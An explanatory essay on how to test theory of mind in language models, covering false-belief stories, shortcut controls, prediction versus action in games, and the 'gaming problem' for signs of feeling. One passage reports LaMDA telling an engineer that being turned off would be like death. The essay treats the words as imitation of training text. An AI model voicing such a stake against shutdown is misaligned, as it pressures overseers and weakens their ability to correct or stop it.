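If Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, she will look there, say it is there if someone asks, and be surprised to find the basket empty. A system that uses her belief to answer questions about these three things should get them all right, or get them all wrong in the same way if it has misread the story. *FANToM* (2023), which uses conversations that people join and leave, includes several types of question that require the same reasoning, and the language models of the time did poorly on it. It is also useful to ask about the person who moved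 the marble, because models have made errors about such characters.

GPT-4o was more consistent at inferring beliefs than tastes. Muchovej and colleagues had it infer Jason's beliefs or tastes from his actions in the fruit problem and the equivalent film problem. The correlation between its inferences in the two problems was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for tastes. A test of belief inference alone would have missed this weakness, although predicting what someone will do requires understanding both their beliefs and their tastes.

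### Avoiding false negatives

The controls that stop shortcuts also make a test longer and more complicated, so a system that does track beliefs may fail it more often. In the last row of the table of invented figures, only 30 per cent of belief trackers pass. A pass is then still strong evidence, but a failure lowers the probability of belief tracking only from 50 to 42 per cent.

Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list everything a test requires besides reasoning about beliefs, such as following several characters or knowing what "transparent" means, and check each requirement separately. For the story about popcorn in a clear bag, a researcher could ask what is in the bag and whether the plastic would hide it. The questions should cover only physical facts, because telling the system what Sam would notice would give away part of the answer.

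The wording of a story can also mislead. One altered story states that Sam cannot smell the popcorn, which nobody would point out if actors performed the scene. In writing, the sentence seems to be there for a reason, so a reader may conclude that the label is her only source of information. In another altered story, a hard drive's label is "confusingly" wrong. The word leads readers to expect that somebody will be confused, although an engineer's boss then tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may be especially prone to reading too much into such details because developers train them to be cooperative. Rakoczy gives a similar explanation for why children fail true-belief controls.

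Giving the same stories to people shows how much of the difficulty comes from the stories. In the passages about David's wine, adults find the true-belief versions somewhat harder than the false-belief ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that models struggle far more than adults with true beliefs, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain the models' difficulty. Ivanova adds that people and models should get the same instructions and the same amount of practice. Researchers also need to say which people they tested, because psychologists rely heavily on participants from rich Western countries, and people from those countries also write a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from.

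How difficult the stories should be depends on what the researcher wants to know. A company planning a chatbot for people in distress needs to know whether the chatbot can handle complicated situations, whatever causes its mistakes. A scientist who wants to know whether a system can track beliefs at all should keep the stories as simple as the controls allow.

### Human answers or a model of minds

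Researchers who agree on how to run the test may still disagree about what a pass would show. Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims that people make when they say a language model "has" theory of mind. The weakest is that its answers match people's. A stronger claim is that it reaches those answers by the same computation as people. The strongest adds that this computation uses a theory-like model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which can also be run backwards to infer beliefs and desires from actions.

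Some researchers think much of the disagreement about language models arises because the two sides rely on evidence about different questions. Most of the favourable evidence concerns whether models' answers match people's, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from altered stories designed to reveal whether models reach those answers in a different way. Both sides can be right, because a model could match people's answers but reach them differently.

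Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to show why a matching answer is not enough. An experimenter puts a red mark on the forehead of a child or an animal, then shows the subject a mirror. If the subject touches its own forehead, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself, but the test would still be useful for children. The same test can therefore be informative about one kind of subject and uninformative about another. Some people overlook this possibility when they argue that if language models pass false-belief tests, then either the models have theory of mind or the tests never measured it in humans.

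Hu and colleagues want researchers to focus on the computation a system performs. Behaviour can provide evidence about that computation if the test differs enough from the training. In a set of problems called AGENT, for example, a system might learn from scenes where someone crosses a bridge instead of walking round a pit, and then be tested on scenes where someone goes through a hole in a barrier instead of walking round it. The system should cope with the change if it has learned that people save effort, but not if it has learned only about bridges.

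However, requiring the *same* computation as in humans is too strict. Psychologists do not agree on what that computation is, and it is unclear what would count as the same computation in a neural network. A system that reliably worked out beliefs in some other way would still have a theory of mind in Premack and Woodruff's sense. Muchovej and colleagues more reasonably require a consistent model of how mental states lead to actions, whether or not it resembles the human one.

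### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Sally's story requires no action from the system. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most tests for language models are "broken" for this reason. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. We normally expect a person who can predict a partner's actions to use that prediction, but Riemer and colleagues say we cannot assume this of a language model.

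They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned one point, a tie none, and a loss cost one. They also asked the models to predict the opponent's moves, and measured how well they played by their regret:

regret per round = (points from the best possible play − points the model won) / number of rounds

A player who responds perfectly has a regret of 0, and one who chooses at random has a regret of about 1.

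| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 97% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 64% | 0.07 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted its opponent's moves correctly but played about as badly as if it had chosen at random. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, played almost perfectly but predicted much less accurately. It did not play well against an opponent that reacted to its moves, where its regret was 0.91. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this mismatch between prediction and action the "knowing-doing gap".

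These results show that a score for prediction cannot replace a score for action. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because the simple program did well at both just by tracking past moves and points. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define theory of mind by the problem it solves and do not require any representation of the opponent's mind. But the program's success means that tests of action also need controls for shortcuts.

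A model may also play badly for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Even when the researchers told Llama 3 what the opponent's next move would be, its regret was 0.24, three times that of the simple program. The model then only had to choose the winning reply, and Riemer and colleagues attribute its difficulty mainly to the long record of earlier rounds it had to read.

Newer models do better, as Sohail and colleagues found when they tested several in an inspection game. In this game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models played the employee against a program that anticipated the employee's choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as 67 human players did on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, earned 14.2 points per round. It earned 22.4 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice first, even though its predictions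 were less accurate than a coin toss, so a higher score is not always due to better prediction.

*EnactToM*, a 2026 benchmark, applies functional theory of mind to agents that act in an environment. A test closer to the Sally story would have a system help someone who is mistaken, as the apes helped the man with two boxes. Prediction is enough for some purposes, as Riemer and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who uses a system only for advice about what others are likely to do can decide for themselves how to respond.

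### The gaming problem

Philosophers have raised a similar concern about tests for feelings. In *What has feelings?* (2023), Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the signs of pain that scientists look for in animals, such as nursing a wound. They argue that these signs lose their value when a system has learned from human data how people behave, because it can then reproduce the signs whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch call this the "gaming problem", and stress that the system need not intend to deceive anyone.

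LaMDA, a Google language model, told the engineer Blake Lemoine that being turned off would be like death. From a person, those words would be good evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training text contained many descriptions of fear that people find convincing, so we should expect it to produce such words even if it feels nothing. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) proposes giving less weight to any sign of feeling that a system may have produced by imitating its training text.

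A right answer about Sally is open to the same objection, since her story is in the training text too. But well-controlled behavioural tests can provide much better evidence about belief tracking than about feelings. Although a system could describe fear perfectly without feeling any, it could not keep giving the right answers to new and varied stories unless something in its processing changed with what the characters believed. Andrews and Birch conclude that tests for feelings in AI must look beyond behaviour to how a system works. Evidence about how a system works is also useful for assessing belief tracking.

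### Whether the standard is unfair

A psychologist may credit a four-year-old with understanding false belief after two short stories and a few control questions. Critics can seem to apply a double standard if they require three hiding places, checks on training data and a dozen versions of each story from an AI system, especially if they add a new requirement whenever a system meets the old ones.

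The usual reply is that children, unlike AI systems, haven't read the test and have the same kind of brain as adults who track beliefs. Muchovej and colleagues also point out that psychologists designed the tests to rule out simple cues that children might use, without considering a subject that had learned from a vast amount of text.

Bayes' rule can account for both differences between a child and an AI system. A child's biology raises the odds, before the test, that she tracks beliefs, and her lack of exposure to the test makes her less likely to pass by a shortcut. Suppose the odds for a child begin at 4 to 1, and that 90 per cent of belief trackers and 20 per cent of shortcut users pass. A pass then raises the odds to 18 to 1. The earlier example reached the same odds from 1 to 1 because only 5 per cent of shortcut users passed. An AI system therefore needs a stricter test than a child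 does to meet the same standard of proof.

The reply is less convincing for four-year-olds. Because a child shares our biology, she will probably track beliefs one day, but the dispute is over whether she already does. She has also had four years to learn simple rules about what people do, and the experiments with a third cupboard suggest that many children pass the ordinary test without reliably tracking belief. The objection is therefore right that psychologists have sometimes accepted too little evidence from children, but that is a reason to test children more carefully rather than to relax the tests for AI systems.

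Some researchers see testing language models as similar to testing children. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell quotes the psychologist Michael Frank, who describes children as "another kind of alien intelligence" and recommends using the methods of developmental psychology on language models.

A fair test of theory of mind cannot require a perfect score, because even attentive adults get some of the passages about David's wine wrong. Critics should say before a test what result would persuade them. Ivanova warns against both enthusiasm based on a few successes and scepticism based on a few failures.

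### What a pass leaves open

Even a pass that meets all seven conditions applies only to the version of the system tested and the kinds of story in the test. A system that does well in English may do worse in a language with less training text. It may also track beliefs only when someone asks about them. People attribute goals and even emotions to triangles moving in a cartoon without being asked, but Hu and colleagues note that language models often need a prompt before they reason in this way. A system could answer every question about Sally correctly and still write a message that assumes its readers know something they have never heard.

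A pass also does not show whether the system has experiences. To predict where Sally will look, a system needs information about what she believes, but it does not need to feel anything. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in a review of Birch's book and other work, say that we do not know how to test for consciousness. A failure would not show whether the system has experiences either, because, as Birch points out, a being can have experiences without understanding that others have them. For example, a newborn would fail any false-belief test, but that is no reason to think she cannot feel pain.
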